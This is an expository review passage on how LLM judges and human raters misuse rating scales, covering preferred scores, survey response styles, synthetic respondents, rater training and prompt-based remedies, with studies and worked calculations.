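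Crowding near the top produces ties. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) checked how often judges gave the higher of two scores to the response GPT-4 preferred. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 50.1% of pairs. Counting ties as correct raised the figure to 92.6%, so the model had given both responses the same score in over 40% of pairs.

An average near the middle can be just as misleading. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had models mark Thai bar examination essays on a scale with half points. Claude Haiku 4.5's 150 scores averaged 5.03, which looks like central tendency. But it gave only 3.5 or 7.5 in the 15 cases that human examiners also marked, and nearly all its other scores were one of those two numbers. One examiner used the whole range from 4 to 10 on those 15 cases. The model's written justifications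 were coherent legal analyses, so the problem seems to be how it turned them into scores.

Some language-model judges give scores near the middle. In *MAGIC* (2025), Gemma 3 12B scored essays from the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions. Its scores clustered near the average, while human scores covered the full range. Strong and weak essays both scored close to the centre, which is the pattern the human literature describes, although the comparison does not measure how noisy the human scores were.

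A judge may also avoid a score because of its instructions. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far chatbots encourage people to treat them as companions, used two judges with the same rubric. One rarely gave a 0, and its average score was 1.26, compared with 0.60 for the other. It probably applied one clause of the rubric to every behaviour, although the clause was written for only one group of them. The two judges ranked the chatbots almost identically, but only one judge's scores showed clear effects in most of the planned comparisons.

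### What the most likely token hides

The software that reads a judge's answer can exaggerate crowding. *TrustJudge* (2025) shows formally that keeping only the most likely score discards the rest of the probabilities. Texts with different probability-weighted mean scores can then get the same final score.

A finer scale does not necessarily reduce ties. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 20% of pairs on a scale from 1 to 99, slightly more often than on a nine-point scale, presumably because the model kept giving the same few numbers. When they instead used the mean score, weighted by the model's probabilities and rounded to a whole number, ties on the 99-point scale fell to 3%. On the nine-point scale, the unrounded mean was right about 72% of the time for pairs that the most likely score had left tied. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, likewise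 report that scores based on the probabilities usually do better.

The weighted mean itself compresses scores somewhat, however. A judge that gives probabilities of 0.7 to a 5, 0.2 to a 4 and 0.1 to a 3 has a most likely score of 5 but a mean of 4.6. A text can get a mean of 5 only if the judge gives 5 a probability of 1. A study that records means will therefore find too few extreme scores even when the judge readily chooses them, and its results are not comparable with those of a study that records the most likely token.

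### Moving the scale

Changing a scale's range can show whether a judge's scores cluster around its middle or around particular numbers. The scores should move with the midpoint in the first case, but stay the same in the second as long as the new scale includes those numbers.

Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score 2,284 of its own answers on several unusual scales. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave the top score 78.9% of the time. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 58.5% of the time. When scores are converted to a range of 0 to 100, an answer that gets 5 on the first scale and 7.0 on the second drops from 100 to 80. A scale from 1.3 to 2.04 distorted scores much less, because the judge often gave 2.0, which is close to the maximum.

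On a scale from 3.7 to 4.7, the judge gave 4.6 most often, in 32.9% of cases. That score is one step below the maximum and no rounder than its neighbours, so roundness does not fully explain why the judge gives some scores more often than others.

Telling the judge to give the stated maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer reduced the problem, especially where answers are clearly right or wrong. On the scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the share of mathematics scores that differed by more than 10 points from their values on the 0-to-5 scale fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. For difficult chatbot prompts, it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. Most of the answers were good, so this experiment is better evidence of which high number the judge chooses than of how it scores weak answers.

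"Preferred scores" is therefore the better general description of judges. It covers the model that gives everything an 8, the one that alternates between 3.5 and 7.5, and those that favour the middle. "Central tendency" should describe only judges that score weak work too high and strong work too low even when a second human rater provides the comparison. Sunkavalli's judges meet that standard on two of four sets of English essays, and severity may explain part of the result.

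The choice of term matters in practice because scores that have only moved towards a centre can be stretched out again. Stretching Claude Haiku 4.5's scores would move 3.5 and 7.5 further apart, but it would not separate essays that have the same score.

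## Extreme, midpoint and agreeing response styles

People who fill in questionnaires also favor certain answers, much like the language-model judges that give almost everything an 8. Some tick "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" whenever possible, some stay in the middle, and others agree with almost anything. Survey researchers call such a habit a response style if it persists whatever the question is about. Response styles are hard to detect because someone who ticks "strongly agree" may in fact agree strongly, and nobody else can check an opinion the way a second marker can check a grade.

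### Telling style from opinion

In papers from 1946 and 1950, the psychologist Lee Cronbach argued that the form of a test affects its results. In a true-or-false test, students who don't know an answer differ in how readily they guess "true". A student who usually guesses "true" gains marks on the true statements and loses them on the false ones, so the score partly reflects this habit. Cronbach concluded that such habits matter most when questions are difficult or ambiguous.

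In 1992, Eric Greenleaf proposed measuring extreme responding with questions on unrelated subjects. A loyal party member may give extreme answers to ten questions about the party, but few people have strong views on ten unrelated subjects, so extreme answers to all ten suggest a response style. Researchers can check for agreeing responding by including both a statement and its opposite. Someone who agrees with both "I like change at work" and "I dislike change at work" is showing a tendency to agree rather than an opinion about change.

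In 2001, Hans Baumgartner and Jan-Benedict Steenkamp studied response styles in consumer surveys from 11 European Union countries. The effect of these styles on a questionnaire's scores depended on how many of its statements were reversed and how far the average answer was from the midpoint. Response styles could also strengthen or weaken the apparent relationship between two attitudes.

Jon Krosnick explains many of these habits as ways to save effort. People who find a question hard, or don't care about the survey, settle for an answer that seems good enough, and agreeing is easier than looking for reasons to disagree. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites Krosnick's estimate that the agreement effect is around 10%. Boredom and tiredness cannot explain the same pattern in a model that receives each question in a new prompt.

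### Ten answers from one person

Suppose a person rates ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements form five pairs of opposites.

| Pair | Answer to the statement | Answer to its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Mean | 4.4 | 2.8 |

Four of the ten answers are at an end of the scale, so the extreme index is 40%. Two are at the midpoint, so the midpoint index is 20%. The person agreed with both statements in pairs 2 and 5, which are 40% of the pairs.

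Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use a finer measure that also takes account of how strongly the person agreed:

opinion = midpoint + ½ × (mean for statements − mean for opposites)

bias = ½ × (mean for statements + mean for opposites) − midpoint

Here the opinion is 3 + ½ × 1.6 = 3.8 and the bias is ½ × 7.2 − 3 = 0.6. A positive bias means a tendency to agree. Using only the five original statements would have given an opinion of 4.4, while using only the opposites and reversing the scores would have given 3.2.

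If all ten statements are about change at work, the extreme index of 40% may just reflect strong views. The bias figure does not have this problem, because a strong opinion pushes the two means in opposite directions.

### Three decisions behind one answer

Ulf Böckenholt, and separately Paul De Boeck and Ivailo Partchev, described tree models for such answers in 2012. These models treat one answer on a five-point scale as the result of up to three decisions: whether to choose the midpoint, which side to take, and whether to go all the way to the end. If m is the probability of choosing the midpoint, a the probability of taking the agreeing side otherwise, and e the probability of then going to the end, the probability of a 5 is:

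P(5) = (1 − m) × a × e

The person in the table chose the midpoint in two of ten cases, so m is 0.2. Of the other eight answers, six were on the agreeing side and four were at an end of the scale, so a is 0.75 and e is 0.5. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.3, which matches the three 5s among the ten answers.

Someone who gave six midpoint answers and four extreme ones would also have an extreme index of 40%, but their e would be 1, because all their non-midpoint answers were extreme. The tree therefore distinguishes between two people who have the same score on the simple index.

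In a full tree model, each decision has its own equation, similar to the Rasch model's, with one term for the person and another for the statement. Researchers cannot tell from the equations alone whether a high e comes from habit or from strong opinions, so they still need questions on unrelated subjects, as Greenleaf proposed.

People's response styles are fairly stable. In 2010, Bert Weijters and colleagues reported on people who had completed two questionnaires a year apart, with different questions. Much of each person's style persisted, and demographics explained little of it.

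Response styles also vary between cultures. In 1995, Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson found that Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than North American students, while students in the United States chose the ends of the scale more often than the other groups. The differences were small and did not change how the countries' average answers compared. Where such differences matter more, researchers can use anchoring vignettes, in which everyone rates the same fictional people, to see how each group uses the scale.

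### Models in the place of employees

Some companies and researchers use language models in place of survey respondents. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, August 2026) compared 37 models with 263 Lithuanian employees who had rated 68 statements about their work and about change in their organisation. The models received profiles of 100 of these employees, with details such as age, education and position, and answered all the statements in the role of each person. *Probable but Not Valid* (October 2026), by the same researchers, extended the comparison to 47 models, with these results.

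| Respondent | Answers at the ends | Answers at the midpoint | Spread of answers to the same statement, people = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27% | 21% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.4% | 33% | 0.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Under 1% | 45% | 0.39 |
| Median of 47 models | 3% | 38% | 0.54 |

All 37 models in the August audit used the ends of the scale less than people did, although the prompt told them to use the full range. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė then told six of the models more explicitly to include the extremes and to vary their answers as a real person would. The share of extreme answers rose only from 4% to 10%. Showing the models three real employees' answers made no difference.

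This looks like a strong midpoint style, but it could also be sensible guessing. The profiles contain little information about how a person answers. In the October audit, a statistical model that used them predicted individual answers only 1.0% better than other employees' overall answer frequencies did. Someone guessing a stranger's answer will often do best with a moderate one, even if many people choose the ends of the scale.

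In response to the statement "I don't like changes", for example, 8 of 30 employees answered 1, 13 answered 2, 8 answered 3 and one answered 4. GPT-5.4 mini, asked repeatedly to answer as each of these people, gave a 2, which is not the midpoint of the scale, in 552 of 560 replies. A 2 is the best guess for any one employee, but the replies show almost none of the variation in the group.

The October audit included 14 "decision models", which return a probability for every possible answer instead of writing text. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė reduced each set of probabilities to a single rounded answer, the spread was only 24% to 59% of the spread in people's answers. The average probabilities were much closer to the frequencies of people's answers, with a distance of 0.04 to 0.16 (0 means identical), compared with 0.22 to 0.41 for the rounded answers. Much of the lost spread in these models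 therefore came from turning a distribution into one number, which also hides differences in judges' scores.

When models that write their answers were run repeatedly for the same employee, their answers varied far less than different employees' answers did, so collecting more replies would not restore the human spread. Newer models may have a narrower spread than older ones. The median was 46% of the human figure for the 11 newest models and 56% for the older ones, but the researchers made so many comparisons that this difference could be due to chance. They suggest that training models to be moderate assistants may be responsible, but they did not test this.

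Overall, the median model leaned towards agreement slightly more than people did, by 0.21 standard deviations, though all six Claude models in the August audit agreed less than people did. The differences were larger when ordinary and reversed statements were considered separately. Compared with people, the median model agreed less with ordinary statements, by 1.20 standard deviations, and more with reversed ones, by 1.40. People mostly agreed with ordinary statements and disagreed with reversed ones, so a pull towards the middle of the scale would produce both shifts even without a tendency to favour "agree".

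A few decision models agreed much more than people did, but not all for the same reason. Solar Decide Flash agreed more with both regular and reversed statements, which fits a general agreeing style. Microsoft-Decision-1 went wrong almost entirely on the reversed statements. Its average answer to "I usually resist new ideas" was 3.86, compared with 1.86 for people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė think it answered most negated statements as if they were positive, which is a reading error, not a response style.

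### Saying yes to both questions

*Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (Tjuatja et al., 2024), an early study, found that changes in wording affected models' survey answers, but not in a consistent, human-like way. Braun points out that its test of agreement had only 176 questions and used phrases such as "wouldn't you say", which can make a "yes" or "no" ambiguous. The study also used models from the generation of GPT-3 and Llama 2.

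Braun ran a larger test with five newer models on legal texts in English, German and Polish. Braun worded some questions neutrally, for example asking whether a contract clause was valid or void. In other versions, Braun asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed. Braun concludes that models tend to answer "no" in English, whether "no" means agreement or disagreement, and finds no clear pattern in German or Polish.

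The published counts don't support this conclusion. For the "disagree" question, Braun compared the number of "no" answers with how often the model had chosen "void" in the neutral version. But a model that answers "no" when asked if it disagrees that a clause is valid is choosing "valid". All five models answered "no" less often than they had chosen "valid" in the neutral version.

A simpler check is to count the "yes" answers. A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one of the two questions about each text, so its total should equal the number of texts. The table shows the results of this check for the 3,394 English texts.

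| Model | "Yes" to "do you agree?" | "Yes" to "do you disagree?" | Total as a share of the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | 126% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | 120% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | 128% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 98% |

Llama-3.1-8B must have said "yes" to both questions for at least 26% of the texts. Four of the five models tended to agree when they contradicted themselves, and in Polish all five did. The German results were mixed. This tendency to agree may not be a human-like agreeing style, since a model that handles the word "disagree" badly could produce the same totals.

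In English, yes-or-no questions led to more rejections than the neutral version, as Braun says. But the neutral version always listed the same option first, so the models may have favoured that option because of its position.

### Personality or answering habit

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a personality questionnaire with 300 statements, each in a new prompt, and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. To measure neuroticism, for example, the questionnaire includes "I worry about things" and reversed statements such as "I keep my cool". People who agreed more with the first kind tended to agree less with the second, with a correlation of −0.82. Across models, the correlation was +0.68, so models that agreed more with one kind also tended to agree more with the other.

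If opinion and bias are independent, the correlation r shows how much of the variation between respondents comes from bias:

share due to bias = (1 + r) / 2

For neuroticism, this gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Across the questionnaire's five personality traits, the figures range from 9% to 16% for people and from 81% to 90% for models. Models' apparent personalities therefore differ mainly because some models lean towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing.

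These percentages describe variation between models, not the amount of bias in each answer. If biases have a standard deviation of 0.4 points in both people and models, while personality traits have a standard deviation of 1.0 in people and 0.2 in models, bias accounts for 0.16/1.16 = 14% of the variance among people and 0.16/0.20 = 80% among models. The share is higher for models because their personalities are more alike, even though the bias is equally large in both groups.

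The ten commercial models were about as biased as the median person on two traits and roughly twice as biased on two others, while the open models were generally worse. Measured by the size of the bias, the best models differ less from people than the percentages suggest, but they are still biased.

The bias also makes poor questionnaires look good. Researchers usually take strong correlations between a questionnaire's items as a sign that the items measure one trait. Across 29 scales and tasks on personality and risk-taking, these correlations fell steeply in models as the share of reversed items rose (r = −0.95), and much less in people (r = −0.41). A model that agrees with every statement will seem to have a coherent personality as long as none are reversed.

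In the audits of synthetic employees, ordinary and reversed statements moved in opposite directions in all 31 models that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė checked. This does not rule out a constant lean, because the audits compared answers by the same model in the roles of different people. A model can respond sensibly to differences between profiles and still have a lean of its own, which becomes visible only in comparison with other models.

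### From questionnaires to judging

If a judge's style of answering survey questions carried over to its scores, developers could use a cheap questionnaire to identify judges that avoid the ends of a scale. Sachdeva and Boudol's hate-speech study is relevant because its nine judges described each comment with survey-style answers, mostly on five-point scales. For some questions, the thresholds between answers were in the wrong order.

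For example, suppose a judge is choosing between three neighbouring answers, "disagree", "neither" and "agree". Suppose also that the comment's hatefulness, the question's difficulty and the judge's severity cancel out, so that only the thresholds matter. If the threshold from "disagree" to "neither" is −1 and the threshold from "neither" to "agree" is 1, the judge chooses "neither" 58% of the time and each of the others 21%. If the two thresholds swap places, "neither" falls to 16% and the others rise to 42% each. With the thresholds in that order, "neither" is never the most likely answer, however mild or hateful the comment, so the three-option scale works almost like a two-option one.

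The judges' thresholds were in order for questions about sentiment, respect, humiliation and whether a comment attacks or defends a group. They were slightly out of order for insults and for calling a group inferior, and had no general order for dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Yet the judges agreed well on violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect) of 0.76, compared with 0.70 for people, and less well on genocide, at 0.55. The high agreement on violence may mean only that the judges skipped the same answers.

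The questions probably cause much of the disorder. A comment either calls for mass killing or it doesn't, so "neither agree nor disagree" is of little use. The human ratings had similar problems, and the researchers who built the human scale reduced the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide to two answers each. Sachdeva and Boudol estimated one set of thresholds per question for all nine judges together, so their results cannot show whether any one judge has its own style.

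The limited evidence on individual models does not suggest a simple link. Answering as a synthetic employee, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the midpoint of the scale about 44% of the time and an endpoint about 2% of the time. When marking Thai bar examination essays, it avoided the middle and gave nearly all of them either 3.5 or 7.5. GPT-6 Luna hardly ever chose an endpoint in the October audit, but an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave the lowest possible score in about a quarter of its ratings of learners' essays. These comparisons mix different scales, languages and tasks, and the second also mixes model versions, so they are only suggestive.

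Meyer and colleagues also found that a model's bias was most consistent within a questionnaire and less consistent between questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Judging essays is at least as different from answering a personality questionnaire as choosing between lotteries is. But Meyer and colleagues did not measure extreme or midpoint styles, and neither they nor Sachdeva and Boudol compared how the same models behave as respondents and as judges.

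An experiment could settle the question by giving several dozen models two tasks that use the same five-point scale. In the first, the models would answer a questionnaire on unrelated subjects that includes a reversed version of every statement. They would not be assigned a persona, since guessing how a stranger would answer could itself produce moderate answers. In the second, they would score texts whose quality several people had already established, with equal numbers of texts at every level. Half the criteria would be positive ("the answer is accurate") and half negative ("the answer contains errors"). The researchers would then calculate the extreme, midpoint and agreement measures for each task and test whether each measure correlates between the two tasks across models.

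Each measure would also need a reliability estimate from two halves of the same task, because noise weakens correlations:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

Correcting for measurement error raises an observed correlation of 0.4 to 0.63 if the two measures have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. Even with 47 models, the 95% interval for the observed 0.4 would run from 0.13 to 0.62, and it should be wider because models from the same company resemble each other.

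Repeating both tasks with letters instead of numbers would help explain any link. If a model picks "3" disproportionately often in both tasks but does not do the same with the letter that replaces it, the bias is toward the digit and should not be called a midpoint style.

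## Training raters and instructing judges before they score

Employers and examination boards try to prevent rating errors by training raters, describing what each point on the scale means, and stopping raters from seeing each other's marks. Developers can do similar things for a language-model judge by changing its prompt or training it further. Some of these measures made human ratings look better without making them more accurate, so developers also need to check a judge's scores against a good reference.

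### Warnings about rating errors

The oldest kind of training teaches raters what halo and leniency are and asks them to avoid both. Stamoulis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, traces it to the 1940s. Workplace studies found that it reduced these errors. In a three-day workshop from 1975, trainees also rated videotaped performances and learned which errors they tended to make, and there were signs of a benefit six months later.

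According to Stamoulis, only three studies published before 1981 checked whether training made ratings more accurate, and none found an improvement. In one of them, from 1980, John Bernardin and Earl Pence measured how far students' ratings were from target scores. Ratings by students who had learned about rating errors were further from the targets than ratings by students with no training.

Bernardin and Pence suggested that the training had taught raters a new habit of giving lower and more varied scores. That habit is harmful if most employees are good, which is likely in a company that selects its staff and loses the weakest. It is also harmful if people who are good at one part of a job tend to be good at the others. A rater who has learned to distrust similar scores might give 2, 4 and 5 to an employee who deserves 4, 4 and 5 on three criteria. The rater shows less halo and leniency,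 but the first score is two points too low.

In *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, Pulakos (1983) randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither. Accuracy training covered the rating scales and which behaviours to look for. Everyone then rated videotaped performances with known target scores. Error training reduced halo but had no effect on leniency or accuracy. Accuracy training improved accuracy and reduced leniency. People who received both were less accurate than those who received only accuracy training.

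The equivalent for a language-model judge is a warning in the prompt. Warnings have not reliably stopped judges from reacting to earlier scores, and Huang and colleagues found that an instruction to think carefully slightly increased the share of anchored answers in factual estimates. A warning against leniency could also repeat the mistake made with human raters, because similar instructions made a judge stricter in *Who Drifted*, and every judge that scored the English essays in *LLM Judges as Raters* was already stricter than the human raters.

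### Practice on scored examples

Bernardin and Ronald Buckley proposed an alternative in 1981, frame-of-reference training, which gives all raters the same standard. Cotten (2004), in *An Examination of the Effects of Rater Training and Individual Prototypes*, lists four steps:

1. Trainees read a description of the job and discuss what it requires.
2. They rate some trial performances and write down their reasons.
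3. The trainer tells them the experts' ratings and explains the reasons for them.
4. The group discusses where its ratings differed from the experts'.

The trial performances should include an outstanding, an average and an unsatisfactory one.

Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, reviewed four kinds of training and treated accuracy separately from halo and leniency. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated that review with more than four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy, though the improvement depended on how researchers measured accuracy. One of the two measures that improved most was "differential accuracy", which Stamoulis describes as in effect a correlation with the target scores, so it is unaffected when a rater scores everyone one point too low.

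In Stamoulis's own experiment, training improved three of the four standard components of accuracy. It did not improve elevation, the error in a rater's overall average, which is the component closest to severity. However, Pulakos's accuracy training reduced leniency, and a 1984 experiment that Stamoulis reviews found an especially clear gain in how close ratings came to the targets. Overall, the evidence that training helps people distinguish good work from bad is stronger than the evidence that it corrects their severity.

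Practice seems to be an important part of the method. Bernardin and Pence also tried an early version with a lecture and discussion but no practice ratings, and the students who received it were no more accurate than untrained ones. Later versions with practice did better, but in several studies only the frame-of-reference group practised, and in one that group trained for twice as long as the error-training group. *Rater training*, which used a more demanding control group to separate the effects of the method's parts, found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy.

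Most of this research is about job performance, and Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy*, notes that far less of it covers large-scale essay marking. The training does not always help. Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or none before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying, and found no significant effect. Davis (2014) found that experienced teachers scoring a language test were already about as consistent as professional raters before they had any training or saw the rubric, possibly because they had seen example responses. Training then increased their agreement.

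### Scored examples for a judge

The simplest counterpart to rater training is to put scored examples in the judge's prompt. In *Specialists or Generalists?*, Idowu and Almasoud (2026) had GPT-5.1 score 450 school essays from 1 to 6, first with only the full official rubric and then with the rubric and 12 scored essays, two for each score. They also tried a version with separate calls for content, structure and language. The table shows how many essays received exactly the human score.

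| Human score | Essays | Rubric only | Rubric and examples | Separate calls, rubric and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 11 | 14 | 22 |
| 2 | 120 | 67 | 66 | 79 |
| 3 | 168 | 97 | 91 | 88 |
| 4 | 103 | 44 | 63 | 59 |
| 5 | 26 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 450 | 221 | 243 | 257 |
| Weighted kappa | – | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

With the examples, the judge matched the human score on 22 more essays, 19 of them with a human score of 4. Weighted kappa rose much more steeply than the number of exact matches, probably because many of the remaining errors became smaller. The judge still misscored most of the essays that humans had given a 5, often giving them a 3 or 4.

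The choice of scored examples affects how accurately a model judges. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) tested Llama models on answers from short structured interviews. The models scored too generously, and high-scoring examples made this worse, while low-scoring ones didn't show what a top answer looks like. With one low, one medium and one high example, weighted kappa on one question rose from 0.215 to 0.363. With four or more examples, accuracy fell and the models' scores moved towards the score of the last example. A scored example therefore also acts as an anchor, and its position in the prompt can matter as much as its content.

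*Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method closer to frame-of-reference training. The model graded several practice texts in turn and saw the correct grade after each one, before it graded the target essay. When the researchers chose practice texts that resembled the target essay, the model's grades often shifted towards those of the most recent practice texts. A fixed set of one perfect, one average and one failed text worked better. Frame-of-reference training uses the same three levels, though usually to teach people the whole range rather than to prevent the last example from dominating.

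Examples may teach a judge which numbers to use without making it better at telling items apart. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026), three models predicted how well reading questions would separate strong students from weak ones. Showing the models four examples with the correct values reduced the typical error of Qwen3-32B from 0.211 to 0.140 and that of GPT-4.1 from 0.193 to 0.144. But among questions at the same language level, the correlation between predicted and actual values stayed close to zero for all three models. Predicting a statistic is a different task from marking an essay, so this is only weak evidence about judges. If the result does apply to them, examples should correct a judge's severity and range more than its mistakes about particular texts, which is roughly the opposite of what Stamoulis found in people.

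The other way to teach a judge is fine-tuning, which is further training on work with correct scores. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) explains that fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, while examples in a prompt do not. In the clock-drawing study, a vision model trained on human-scored drawings had a smaller average error than GPT-5, even when GPT-5 had 30 scored examples in its prompt. This result is encouraging, but the two models are very different. A fair test would compare the same judge before and after fine-tuning, on new work scored by people who did not supply the training scores.

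### Describing the points on the scale

In 1963, Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall proposed rating scales that describe concrete behaviour at each level. People who know the job help choose the criteria and supply examples of good and bad performance. On a scale for how a salesperson deals with customers, a high score might be described as "asks what the customer needs before suggesting a product", instead of just "good" as on an ordinary scale.

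These scales have done surprisingly little for accuracy. Pulakos reviews comparisons in which no format was clearly best and behavioural scales sometimes did worse than simpler ones, and suggests that raters given a new form keep using their familiar categories unless trained to use the new ones. Stamoulis describes a later experiment by Pulakos that supports this, in which training improved accuracy when it matched the kind of rating the raters had to give.

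For a language-model judge, the counterpart to rater training is a detailed rubric, with the advantage that the model has the full text in front of it each time it scores. But Idowu and Almasoud's judge had the full official rubric and still matched the human score on only 49% of essays, so examples may still add a lot. Descriptions of scores seem to work best when the judge can check whether a response meets them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with unusual scales, defining the top score improved consistency much more for mathematics than for chatbot prompts, where "excellent" is a matter of opinion. This does not show that the scores became more accurate.

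### How long the scale should be

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six models score each of 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks and covered tasks such as judging toxicity, rating summaries and comparing the meanings of sentences. Raters could give fractions on every scale, so the experiment tested the range of the numbers and not how many different scores were available.

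The researchers compared the average human score with the average model score using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of scores are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one group is consistently stricter.

| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of sentences (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
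| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall and on four of the six benchmarks, but its lead over 0–100 was small, and each benchmark contributed only 25 items. GPT-4o, Qwen and DeepSeek agreed best with people on 0–5. Llama did equally well on 0–5 and 0–100, and Gemini and Mistral did best on 0–100, though Gemini's margin was very small.

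The 0–10 scale may have done poorly partly because of who the human raters were. The six men agreed with each other less on that scale (0.836, compared with 0.904 on 0–5), while the six women were equally consistent on both. The men's agreement with the models also fell more, from 0.839 to 0.751, compared with 0.831 to 0.805 for the women.

The scale affected agreement less than the task did. Even on the 0–5 scale, agreement was above 0.85 for toxicity and below 0.6 for summaries. A developer could reasonably start with 0–5, but should check it on the actual task, particularly when quality is a matter of opinion.

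### Marking each item independently

Schools often have two people mark the same work without seeing each other's scores. This keeps one marker's errors from affecting the other's score, which makes their average and their agreement more trustworthy.

For a judge, the counterpart is a clean context, a new prompt for each item with no earlier items, scores or verdicts. This removes the influences found in studies of batches and revision loops. It also removes useful information if the earlier score was reliable, but a developer can still combine the two scores afterwards with whatever weights they choose.

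Two clean calls to one model are less independent than two people, because both calls use the same weights and tend to repeat the same mistakes. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, differences between repeated calls accounted for 7.8% of the variation in the Portuguese scores, and averaging more calls could remove no more than that. Much of that 7.8% came from the temperature setting. A second judge from another company is closer to a second human marker, though the two models may still share some errors.

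### Separate calls for separate criteria

The same idea applies to the sub-scores that a judge would otherwise give in one reply. Sunkavalli had six inexpensive judges score 125 of the Portuguese essays again, with a separate call for each of the five criteria, for a total of 3,750 calls. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation between sub-scores that remained after a many-facet Rasch model had accounted for each essay's overall quality and each judge's severity. The median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges showed less halo.

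Sunkavalli did not test whether the separate sub-scores were more accurate. That matters because Pulakos's error training for human raters also reduced halo but left accuracy unchanged. Pulakos cites an analysis of four studies in which raters with more halo were, if anything, slightly more accurate. Good essays are often good in several ways, so some of the correlation between sub-scores is real.

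It is also unclear whether judges have more halo than human raters. When Sunkavalli compared the two on the same two sets of English essays, the judges' median halo was 0.19 on the first set and 0.37 on the second. The human raters' figures were 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. An earlier comparison across different essays had suggested that judges have more halo, and Sunkavalli considers the question open because the measure varies greatly with the data used to fit the model.

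Idowu and Almasoud's separate calls provide some evidence about accuracy, but only for the overall score. Three calls each scored one aspect of an essay with instructions to ignore the others, and a fourth combined the results. With examples in the prompts, this added 14 exact matches. Most of the gain was among weak essays, which the researchers attribute to a rule that the fourth call give a 1 if any of the three scores was a 1. Without examples, the separate calls produced slightly fewer exact matches than a single call (47.6% against 49.1%), so the rule and the examples may have helped more than the separation did. The method also needs four times as many calls.

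### Considering the opposite

The "consider the opposite" technique asks raters who have already seen an anchor to think of reasons it might be wrong. In an experiment published in 2000, Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer asked car experts to value a used car after hearing a high or low price. The price had less influence on experts who first gave reasons against it. This fits the theory of selective recall, since looking for reasons against the anchor brings other facts to mind.

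A developer could ask a judge to argue against an earlier score before giving its own. In the closest test, Huang and colleagues had models reason from independent criteria, which reduced the anchoring caused by explicit comparisons in both models they tried. But the models did not have to argue against the anchor, and they were estimating facts rather than giving scores. Other extra steps have had mixed results. Step-by-step analysis made GPT-4.1 more sensitive to an earlier score, and asking for several estimates reduced anchoring in one model and increased it in another.

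A language model asked for counter-arguments to a score will usually produce some, even if the score is right. If these arguments then influence its scoring, it will move away from good scores as readily as from bad ones. An experiment should therefore show judges both correct and incorrect earlier scores and measure how far the final scores are from a reliable reference in each case.

### Why the methods carry over only in part

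A trained person remembers the scored examples, but GPT-5.1 needed the same 12 essays in its prompt for each of the 450 it scored.

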